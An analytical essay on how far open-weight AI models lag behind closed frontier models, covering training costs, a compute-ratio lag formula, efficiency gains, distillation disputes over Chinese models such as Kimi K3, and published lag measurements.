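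Publishing a very large model also gives away less than it seems to. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so most have to pay someone to host it. Moonshot was already short of chips in July, so other hosts took few customers it could have served itself. If Moonshot had more chips, it would lose more sales to those hosts.

These companies are also trying to get more from their open models. The license of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, according to Alderson. DeepSeek raised its output-token prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold on August 16, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model. Competing hosts limit how much developers can raise prices.

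### Pooled and public money

If companies stopped publishing strong models, governments or groups of companies could pay for open ones instead. Existing projects are far too small to pay for frontier models. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for open models at Ai2, the institute that develops the Olmo models. Grok 4's final training run alone cost an estimated $490 million, more than three times that total.

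OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about twenty European universities, companies and computing centers, has a budget of €37.4 million. That is in the range of what DeepSeek probably spent on R&D compute to produce its V3 model. However, the budget understates OpenEuroLLM's resources because the project can also apply for time on public supercomputers.

Developers with free computing time can train large open models. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a model called Apertus on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per weight per token, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 but only about an eightieth as much as Grok 4.

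Governments could pay for much more. The European physics laboratory CERN spends over a billion Swiss francs a year, which would cover an annual training run the size of Grok 4's but not the research behind a frontier model. Even the lower guess for Anthropic's R&D compute is $12 billion a year, and matching that would take 24 companies or countries contributing $500 million a year each.

Pooling also has a free-rider problem. Anyone can download the finished model, so each potential member would prefer to let the others pay. A consortium can offset this by giving members earlier access or a say in what the model is good at. Governments may also care more about having a model that no foreign company can withdraw. But public and pooled projects now mainly support research and languages that companies neglect, and their budgets would have to grow substantially for them to replace Meta or Moonshot.

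### Fewer releases at the top, or different companies making them

In an essay written before Meta's return, Alderson argued that open weights were disappearing. Meta had stopped publishing its new models, Alibaba was holding some back, and several licenses had become stricter. Alderson feared that within about a year, most of the best models from formerly open developers might stay closed. DeepSeek, whose license had become more permissive, was the main exception.

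Events so far don't support the forecast, since large releases are not becoming rare even though training has become far more expensive. Between July and early December 2026, Thinking Machines published Inkling, Meta published Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, Moonshot published two flagship models, and Amazon published Ergo. Kitson adds Large 4, a trillion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Alderson was more clearly right about the terms, since Meta's new license requires more than Llama's did.

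However, different companies now publish their best models. In 2024 Meta published its flagship, Llama 3.1 405B, and funded it with advertising revenue. By late 2026 Meta and Alibaba were keeping their top models closed, and the best open-weight model came from Moonshot, a start-up with no other large business. The supply of top open-weight models is therefore more vulnerable to rising costs than before, because Moonshot has to fund its next training run with money from investors and from customers who could get the same model from another host.

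The loss of one such company would matter, but other open-weight models would limit the effect. On December 3, the lag was 93 days with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had never published any weights, the lag would have been at most 177 days, or twelve weeks longer, because Ergo was that far behind.

Holding back the best model for a set time also adds only a fixed delay, while the cost argument depends on a lag that keeps growing. If Meta always publishes a model two months after launching it, its open model stays two months behind its closed one, however much its training runs cost. The lag would keep growing only if companies waited longer each time or stopped publishing large models, and in 2026 Meta and Amazon moved in the other direction.

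## How a difference in spending turns into a lag in months

The argument's fourth premise, that more spending buys a lasting lead, is correct, but the length of the lead depends on the ratio of closed to open developers' spending, not the difference in dollars. Under plausible assumptions, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of between five months and a year, and doubling that advantage adds only about two months.

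### What ten times the compute buys

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP improves a model about as much as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step costs ten times as much.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of training compute on capability. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It then compares Llama models that Meta trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Ten times the compute raised the score by about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold increase in compute was worth about eight months of frontier progress. Estimates for the three Llama generations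 in the study range from six to ten months.

Other measures follow a similar pattern. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that multiplying compute by a given factor multiplies the time horizon by a roughly constant factor. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and the gains level off slightly at the highest levels of compute.

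Scores on a single benchmark behave differently because they have a ceiling. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used several thousand models to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks, so extra compute raises scores a lot in the middle of the range and little near the top. Even a small gain near the top can require much more compute. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

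The shape of these curves affects the score gap much more than the lag. If two developers have the same effective compute, their models should be about equally capable, whether the curve is straight or S-shaped. So the lag is the time since the closed developer reached the effective compute that the open-weight developer has now.

### The formula

Suppose the closed developer's effective compute grows by a factor Gc each year and the open-weight developer's by a factor Go. At the start, the closed developer has R times as much. After t years, the open-weight developer has Goᵗ ÷ R times the closed developer's starting amount. The closed developer had that much L years earlier, when its own effective compute had grown by Gc⁽ᵗ⁻ᴸ⁾. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

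L = ln R ÷ ln Gc + t × (1 − ln Go ÷ ln Gc)

The first term is the lag at the start, and the second is how much it has grown since. If both developers' effective compute grows at the same rate, the second term is zero and the lag never changes.

To get a lag in months from the formula, we need a value for Gc. Training compute for the largest language models grows about fivefold a year. The gain from better software (algorithms and data) is much harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives Anson Ho's best guess as about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how the lag changes with this figure. All rows assume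 that the closed developer's compute grows fivefold a year and that both sides share the software gains.

| Software gain per year | Lag at a compute ratio of 10 | Yearly growth of the lag if open-weight compute only triples | Effective compute ratio implied by a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12.0 months | 2.7 months | 2.2 |
| 3-fold | 10.2 months | 2.3 months | 2.5 |
| 10-fold | 7.1 months | 1.6 months | 3.7 |
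| 50-fold | 5.0 months | 1.1 months | 6.3 |

The threefold row is close to the older estimates that many analyses still use. With Ho's newer guess, the lag at a tenfold ratio falls from ten months to seven, because the whole field improves tenfold sooner. Seven months is close to the eight calculated from the Llama models without using a software growth rate.

Suppose a closed developer spends $1 billion on a training run, its open-weight rival spends $100 million, and the rival is seven months behind. Both then raise their budgets 3.5-fold a year. Two years later they spend about $12 billion and $1.2 billion. The difference has grown from $0.9 billion to $11 billion, but the rival is still seven months behind.

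The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so very large differences in spending produce modest lags. With tenfold software gains, doubling the ratio adds about two months, and a ratio of 100 gives a lag of only fourteen months. If export controls double what a Chinese developer pays for each operation, its lag also grows by about two months.

A slowdown across the industry could leave open-weight models further behind in time even if nobody's relative budget changed. If everyone's compute only doubled each year, a tenfold ratio would eventually mean a lag of nine months instead of seven, because the closed developers would have taken longer to achieve their last tenfold increase.

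### How fast the lag could widen

Recent budgets suggest that open-weight developers' effective compute is growing a little more slowly than closed developers'. Costs at Alibaba's AI labs and apps grew about 2.3-fold in a year, while compute spending has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If these rates continued and chips improved equally for everyone, Alibaba would fall roughly one to two months further behind each year. This is a very rough estimate, since all three figures include the cost of serving users.

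A change in closed developers' pace also takes time to affect the lag. If closed developers sped up today and the best open-weight model was seven months behind, the lag would not change for seven months, because the open-weight developer would still be matching capabilities that closed developers had reached before speeding up. The score gap would start to grow immediately. If the open-weight developer slowed down instead, the lag and the score gap would both start to grow immediately.

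In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) therefore separates the usual backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one, the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the backward-looking measure when Moonshot unveiled it in July. But scaling01 expected Chinese models to take eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April. Although the forward-looking figure is a forecast from trend lines and relies on an estimated score for Mythos, it is a better guide to a recent lead.

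### If followers don't share the software gains

The table above assumes that both sides get the same software gains each year. Open-weight developers learn a great deal from published work, but closed developers keep some methods secret, and finding new methods takes experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments, so over time a developer whose compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale gets half the software progress.

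If every developer had to discover everything for itself in this way, a poorer developer would go through the same history as a richer one, only later. With a tenth of the compute, it would lag by however long compute takes to grow tenfold, which is seventeen months at fivefold growth a year. If its compute only tripled each year, the lag would widen by almost four months a year instead of 1.6. Reality is somewhere between full sharing and none, and the short lags of recent years suggest it is much closer to full sharing.

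Even a published method may help a rich developer more than a poor one. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. To do equally well, the transformer needed about a sixth of the compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. These runs were tiny by modern standards, so the exact numbers may not hold at the frontier, but other methods may well behave the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only if the developer has enough training compute to use them.

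The formula can account for this by giving the open-weight developer a smaller software gain. If closed developers gained tenfold in software each year and open-weight developers only eightfold from the same ideas, the lag would grow by about 0.7 months a year even if both groups' spending grew at the same rate. This is one way the fourth premise could be right.

### Jumps, thresholds and AI that does research

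Effective compute grows less smoothly than the formula implies. The reasoning models OpenAI introduced in September 2024 relied on a new way to use reinforcement learning, and a rival without that method could not make up for its absence simply by waiting for better chips. Until a follower works out such a method, its lag can grow by up to a month every month. Progress at the frontier also sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. An 8-point gap corresponds to a lag of about sixteen months at the old pace but only seven at the new one.

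Too little public data exists on post-training compute to say whether its returns follow the same logarithmic pattern. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their forecast of converging models holds for reinforcement learning. They derived it for models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. A model that practices on new tasks might keep finding more to learn.

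The value of a lead also depends on what customers need. A smartphone can now run a chess program that beats any human, so someone who only wants to beat the world champion gains nothing from running one in a data center. But where only the best model wins anything, as in a competition for a single contract, even a tiny lead can be worth a lot.

Many uses of AI fall between these cases. At the time of scaling01's analysis, time horizons in software engineering were doubling about every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as open-weight models can. When the best closed model can do 10-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can do 3-hour ones. A year later, with the same lag, the figures are 80 and 24 hours. A company whose longest task takes eight hours would need a closed model at first but could use either a year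 later. A company that always wants to delegate the longest possible projects would keep paying for the closed model.

The largest uncertainty is how much AI will speed up its own developer's research. A company with more compute can put more copies of its best model to work on the next one, so the lag could grow even at a fixed compute ratio, as Epoch AI pointed out in April. There is already some evidence of faster work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people who contribute to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

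If such help doubled closed developers' software gains from tenfold to twentyfold a year while open-weight developers stayed at tenfold, the lag would eventually grow by 1.8 months a year. It would grow about as fast if, instead, open-weight developers' compute tripled each year while closed developers' grew fivefold. The effect of AI help would be smaller if open-weight developers also used AI for research, as they surely would, though with fewer chips and older models.

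It could also be far larger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. This requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough, and the amount of research each chip can do to rise quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The second was usually harder to meet, and its central estimate was barely above the threshold. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training or experiments, which would make continued acceleration less likely. If progress did keep accelerating, no fixed value of Gc would describe it, and a lag of a few months could mean a very large difference in capability.

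### The wait between releases

The formula compares smooth curves, but a developer's actual lag grows between releases and drops with each new one. As long as closed models keep improving, the developer's average lag is its lag on the day of a release plus half the time until its next release.

Moonshot released six main Kimi models from July 2025 to November 4, 2026, not counting one minor update, at an average interval of 96 days. If each had been 64 days behind at release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, Moonshot's lag would have grown from 64 days at each release to 160 days just before the next, for an average of 112 days.

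Slower releases raise the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot released a model only once every twelve months, its average lag would be about 246 days. Releases from other open-weight developers would shorten the wait. If two developers alternated releases at equal intervals, with models equally far behind at release, the part of the average lag that comes from waiting would be halved.

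People also tend to discuss the gap when it is at its smallest. Lambert observed in February that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts people to say that open models are closer than ever. The lag can then grow by several months before the next such model appears. That swing is larger than the one or two months a year that unequal budgets might add, so detecting their effect could take several years of data.

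### Actual models do better than the formula

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that the best closed model then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took 2.7 × 10²⁵. An open-weight developer with no compute disadvantage should have no lag, and Epoch AI did rate Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

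Later open-weight models nearly matched closed ones with much less compute. The pairs below come from Epoch AI's table of models, which lists training compute and ECI scores.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Compute ratio | Days between releases | ECI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (4.0 × 10²⁴) | 8 | 93 | 142.0 and 142.2 |
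| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴) | 11 | 173 | 150.0 and 148.2 |
| Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10²⁴) | 119 | 145 | 147.4 and 146.5 |

If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 1.8-fold in 93 days and threefold in 173 days. DeepSeek had one-eighth as much compute as Anthropic, and Moonshot had one-eleventh as much as OpenAI. Shared software progress therefore leaves a factor of about four or five unexplained in both cases.

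The true factor could easily be smaller. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative", and its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is wide enough that the ratio for that model could be below three. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly lower than GPT-5, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

The third pair is more informative about Grok 4 than about DeepSeek. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. Ho notes that treating the difference between these two closed models as a month of software progress would give an absurd growth rate of 5¹² a year. Grok 4's suspected inefficiency is a more likely explanation.

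Working backward from the lag gives a similar result. In the first five months of 2026, open-weight models were four months behind on average, or six months if they had to match a closed model's score exactly. Assuming tenfold software gains, those lags imply an effective compute ratio of about four to seven. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, which implies a ratio of only two. Epoch AI estimates that the actual compute ratio is higher, at around ten.

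One explanation is that repeating an achievement takes less compute than achieving it first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score. By that measure, the requirement falls about 60-fold a year. In the 173 days between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, it would have fallen sevenfold, which accounts for most of the elevenfold difference in compute. This faster rate includes whatever followers save by copying methods and training on the outputs of closed models.

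## How followers match a capability for less than it first cost

The cost of reaching any given capability falls severalfold every year, so the argument's fifth premise, that followers have no cheap substitute for the leaders' spending, is wrong if taken literally. But most of what lowers the cost also helps the leaders, so falling costs alone don't bring followers closer. Distillation is the main exception, and nobody has measured how much it shortens the lag.

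### What a billion-dollar capability costs a year later

According to Epoch AI, a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year as it did the year before. Anson Ho guesses that better algorithms and data also cut the compute needed for a given capability about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a similar range for the published estimates, from 3-fold to 60-fold.

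Suppose a final training run costs $1 billion and produces a model with some new capability. The table shows what a run that reaches the same capability would cost a year later.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Cost with that year's chips | Cost with the old chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $336 million | $500 million |
| 10-fold | $67 million | $100 million |
| 50-fold | $13 million | $20 million |

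The last column is closer to what a Chinese developer would pay if it can't get new Nvidia chips. On the central estimate, it pays 50% more than a developer that can, but still a tenth of the original price.

These figures cover only the final training run, as does the $5.6 million reported for DeepSeek-V3. If the follower's final run took the same share of its R&D compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, a follower with a $67 million final run would spend $300–700 million on R&D compute in total, which is a lot for a start-up. Meanwhile, at the current growth rate, the leader's next run would cost $3.5 billion.

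The tenfold figure is uncertain because few models have both a known compute figure and the right score to compare, so direct estimates vary widely. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a central value of ten. MIRI's 60-fold figure depends on how heavily its author chose to weight each capability level. Epoch AI's summary of the literature gives that work's median as 16-fold and its author's overall guess as 20-fold.

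Comparing individual models can give slower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates from this a gain of only twofold to fivefold a year. The comparison covers one pair of models on one test, but it is a useful check on the higher estimates.

Finished models also get cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and that better algorithms account for about a factor of three. This lowers training costs too, because most of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to run the model as it attempts tasks.

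### What a follower doesn't have to find out

A follower can skip some of the failed experiments that the leader paid for, because it knows the capability is possible and often knows roughly how to build it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest for predicting the shapes of proteins in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of AlphaFold's design had built RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train, but it was less accurate, scoring 80 on the contest's accuracy measure to AlphaFold's 90.

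Followers that copy still need to do research. Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months.

Better data may matter more than better algorithms. If training efficiency rose tenfold each year, it would have risen about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Ho doubts that differences in the models' design can explain a factor that large. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks the developers care about. A follower can buy some of this data or generate it with someone else's model.

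### Two methods from recent open-weight models

Open-weight developers have also found their own ways to cut training costs. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3, but sparser. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts (separate blocks of weights) per token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active for each one. Training on a token therefore takes about 1/27 of the compute it would take if the token passed through all the weights.

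The real saving is smaller than 27-fold, because a model that used all 2.8 trillion weights for every token would probably be better. Moonshot's comparison with its own Kimi K2, also a mixture-of-experts model, is fairer. Moonshot says K3's training is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, which *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains as improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. That gain comes from the sparser experts, two other design changes, and better data and training recipes combined.

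K2 came out in July 2025, a year before K3, so the 2.5-fold gain is about a year's progress at one of the best open-weight developers. That is well below Ho's guess of tenfold, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since Ho's includes gains from post-training. The difference is still another reason to be wary of the higher estimates.

The other method reduces the computation needed for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Standard attention compares every token with all previous tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that compresses each group of neighboring tokens into a single entry, then compares each new token with only a limited number of those entries, plus a short stretch of recent text.

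In an invented example, a million-token text is compressed a hundredfold into 10,000 entries, and each new token is compared with 1,000 of them. That is about a thousandth of the comparisons that standard attention would require at that point. The overall saving is much smaller, because choosing the entries also takes computation and attention is only one part of the model. The method saves little on short texts. DeepSeek says it makes texts of a million tokens practical, which is useful for agents that work on one task for hours.

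DeepSeek also published code for this design, so Anthropic or OpenAI can use it too.

### Why efficiency alone doesn't narrow the gap

The main objection to treating efficiency as a way to catch up is that the leader can adopt the same methods. Suppose a closed developer has ten units of compute and an open-weight developer has one. A new method makes every operation twice as productive, and both adopt it. They now have the equivalent of twenty units and two units, respectively. The open-weight model is better than before, but the closed developer still has ten times as much effective compute.

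A capability can become cheaper to match without the gap between leaders and followers narrowing, and for some purposes only the cost matters. *The Closing Window* focuses on the absolute level of capability. If the compute needed to build a dangerous model keeps falling, a small, unmonitored cluster will eventually be enough to build one, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

Followers may be even worse off than this objection implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save more compute at larger scales, which favors the leaders, though this finding rests on a long extrapolation from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to training runs of 10²³.

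The flow of published methods also supports the objection, since it runs mostly from open developers to closed ones. Moonshot and DeepSeek describe their designs in detail, while closed developers publish much less. Rich developers also copy, and Ho has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

Still, the biggest ideas have mostly come from the leaders. Ho lists modern language models based on the transformer, the scaling laws that guide training, and reasoning models, all of which came from Google or OpenAI. A follower gains more from learning about such a breakthrough than a leader gains from a better attention design, at least until both have the breakthrough. So the objection holds well for regular published improvements, but less well just after a leader has shown that something new is possible,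 when there is a lot to copy and only followers are copying.

Followers also gain more than the leader from training on other developers' model outputs. The best model to learn from is usually stronger than the one being trained, and no other developer has a stronger model than the leader's.

### What distillation can transfer

Distillation, as Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2015, trains a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Closed developers' services don't return enough of these probabilities to do this. People now use the term for training a model on only a stronger model's answers.

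*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists other uses of the stronger model: writing practice problems, cleaning a dataset, or grading the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Each saves compute that the follower would otherwise spend running its own models.

DeepSeek gave a good public example when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows Epoch AI's summary of the results on a mathematics contest (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH), and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

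| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, middle | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training material came to about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 18 trillion on which Alibaba had pretrained the largest Qwen2.5 model. Distillation worked with so little data because Alibaba had already paid for that pretraining, so the 4 billion tokens understate the full cost. The small models also kept far less of the teacher's skill at hard problems than at easier ones.

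How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the skill. Epoch AI found that the distilled models matched results on MATH with orders of magnitude less pretraining compute, but the saving on GPQA was only severalfold. There is less evidence about the savings across a broad range of abilities. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Ho guesses from examples like these that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage severalfold.

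A model's answers don't show how its developer arranged the chips or designed the network. A student model trained on those answers still has to do its own reinforcement learning, which requires its own attempts at each task. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation helped on most of the reasoning tasks it tested, and that much stronger teachers generally helped more. On three tasks, including one about spotting formal fallacies, distillation helped little and a stronger teacher gave no consistent advantage.

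Using the strongest available model as the teacher can also give worse results. Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today* (August 2026) that the builders of leading fully open models have had a hard time switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful for getting started in a new area, such as research-level physics, where a developer has no good examples of its own. Much work remains after that, and distillation's share of the final result shrinks as reinforcement learning contributes more.

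A White House memo of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thinks this is out of date and points to the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can surpass the original if it also learns in other ways. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that to internal distillation from Opus. But training on another model's outputs alone can only bring a follower toward a level that someone else has already reached.

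### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, in violation of its terms. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, lists about 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Lambert judged DeepSeek's share too small to matter. The MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges might come to 150–400 billion tokens, which is substantial, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for the comparable stage of its training.

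CNAS treats such campaigns as a threat to national security. It infers that they work mostly from the companies' behavior, arguing that if distillation weren't helping firms in such a competitive market, using it "would be a remarkable strategic error". It also cites remarks by Chinese researchers about their industry's reliance on shortcuts. This is decent evidence that the companies found distillation worthwhile, but it doesn't show much about how far behind they would be without it.

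The most prominent accusation came in July, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop the model. *What is China’s Kimi K3* (Liu, 2026) reports that Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied using distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply from another employee, Randy Xian, who said that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. It also reports that other researchers complained of a lack of evidence.

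The dates strongly favor Moonshot, though not quite as strongly as Xian suggested. scaling01 counts 37 days between the two launches. Even that is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it is long enough for some late fine-tuning. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. That doesn't settle whether Moonshot learned from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

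Chinese critics object to the charge itself. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a double standard, since American academics built well-known models such as Alpaca and Vicuna from the outputs of GPT models. It adds that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor example is less comparable, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Fudan's stronger argument is that distillation can't explain DeepSeek's attention designs, which American developers had not made available to copy.

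In November Reuters published the broadest survey of distillation so far, which AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and concludes that the practice has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. In another, from February 2026, a team used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents.

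These examples show that distillation is common, but they are weak evidence of its role at the frontier, because GPT-4o was almost two years old by February 2026 and ten thousand examples is a small dataset. Reuters reported conflicting views on that role. A US official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

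### How many months distillation might be worth

No published measurement settles how much Chinese models gain from distillation. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and at frontier scale the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and science and worse at abstract puzzles, but either distillation or a focus on skills that customers pay for could produce that pattern.

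scaling01 tried an indirect approach and looked for a date when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. Since about August to October 2025, Chinese developers have gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. But scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate, and notes that catching up may simply be easier, or that the analysis picked out the two fastest Chinese companies.

If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three to five, which is one reading of Ho's "several times", the lag formula implies that it shortens the lag by roughly three to five months. The seven-month lag expected at a tenfold compute ratio would then fall to between two and four months. Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months, which is consistent with this estimate. It would also be consistent with distillation having no effect, if the true compute ratio were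 about four. The calculation may count some gains twice, because the tenfold yearly figure partly reflects distilled models.

If closed developers stopped distillation altogether, the same arithmetic suggests that the lag would rise by up to three to five months and then level off. It would keep growing only if something else were widening it. One of Reuters' sources already partly blamed better safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies like Moonshot most, since large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

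Followers would also still be able to train on outputs from each other's models. Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, and anyone may download K2.5 and do the same. Such a teacher model is some months behind the frontier, but closed developers cannot withdraw it.

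## What measurements of the lag show so far

Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones shows no clear trend on public indexes of general ability, and most recent estimates fall between two and six months. The lag is longer, often six to ten months, on tests that developers can't see in advance. If rising costs alone determined the lag, it should have grown in the three years after GPT-4, because the most expensive known training run of mid-2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. But the evidence is too noisy to rule out slow growth of about a month a year.

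In 2024, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, who also led the study of training costs, gave a much higher estimate. He said the best open models matched closed ones with "a lag of about one year", according to TIME. The table compares this with the main estimates since.

| Source and date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, quoting Epoch AI, 2024 | Time open models took to match earlier closed ones | About 1 year |
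| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average over ECI score levels, January 2023 – October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average over days on the ECI, January 1 – May 28, 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if near-ties don't count |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the first closed model of an era | 8.5 months for reasoning, 4.8–6 months for agents |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |
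| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Time since a closed model reached the same index score | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

The drop from a year to about three months is not a trend, because the two figures come from different methods.

### One model, several lags

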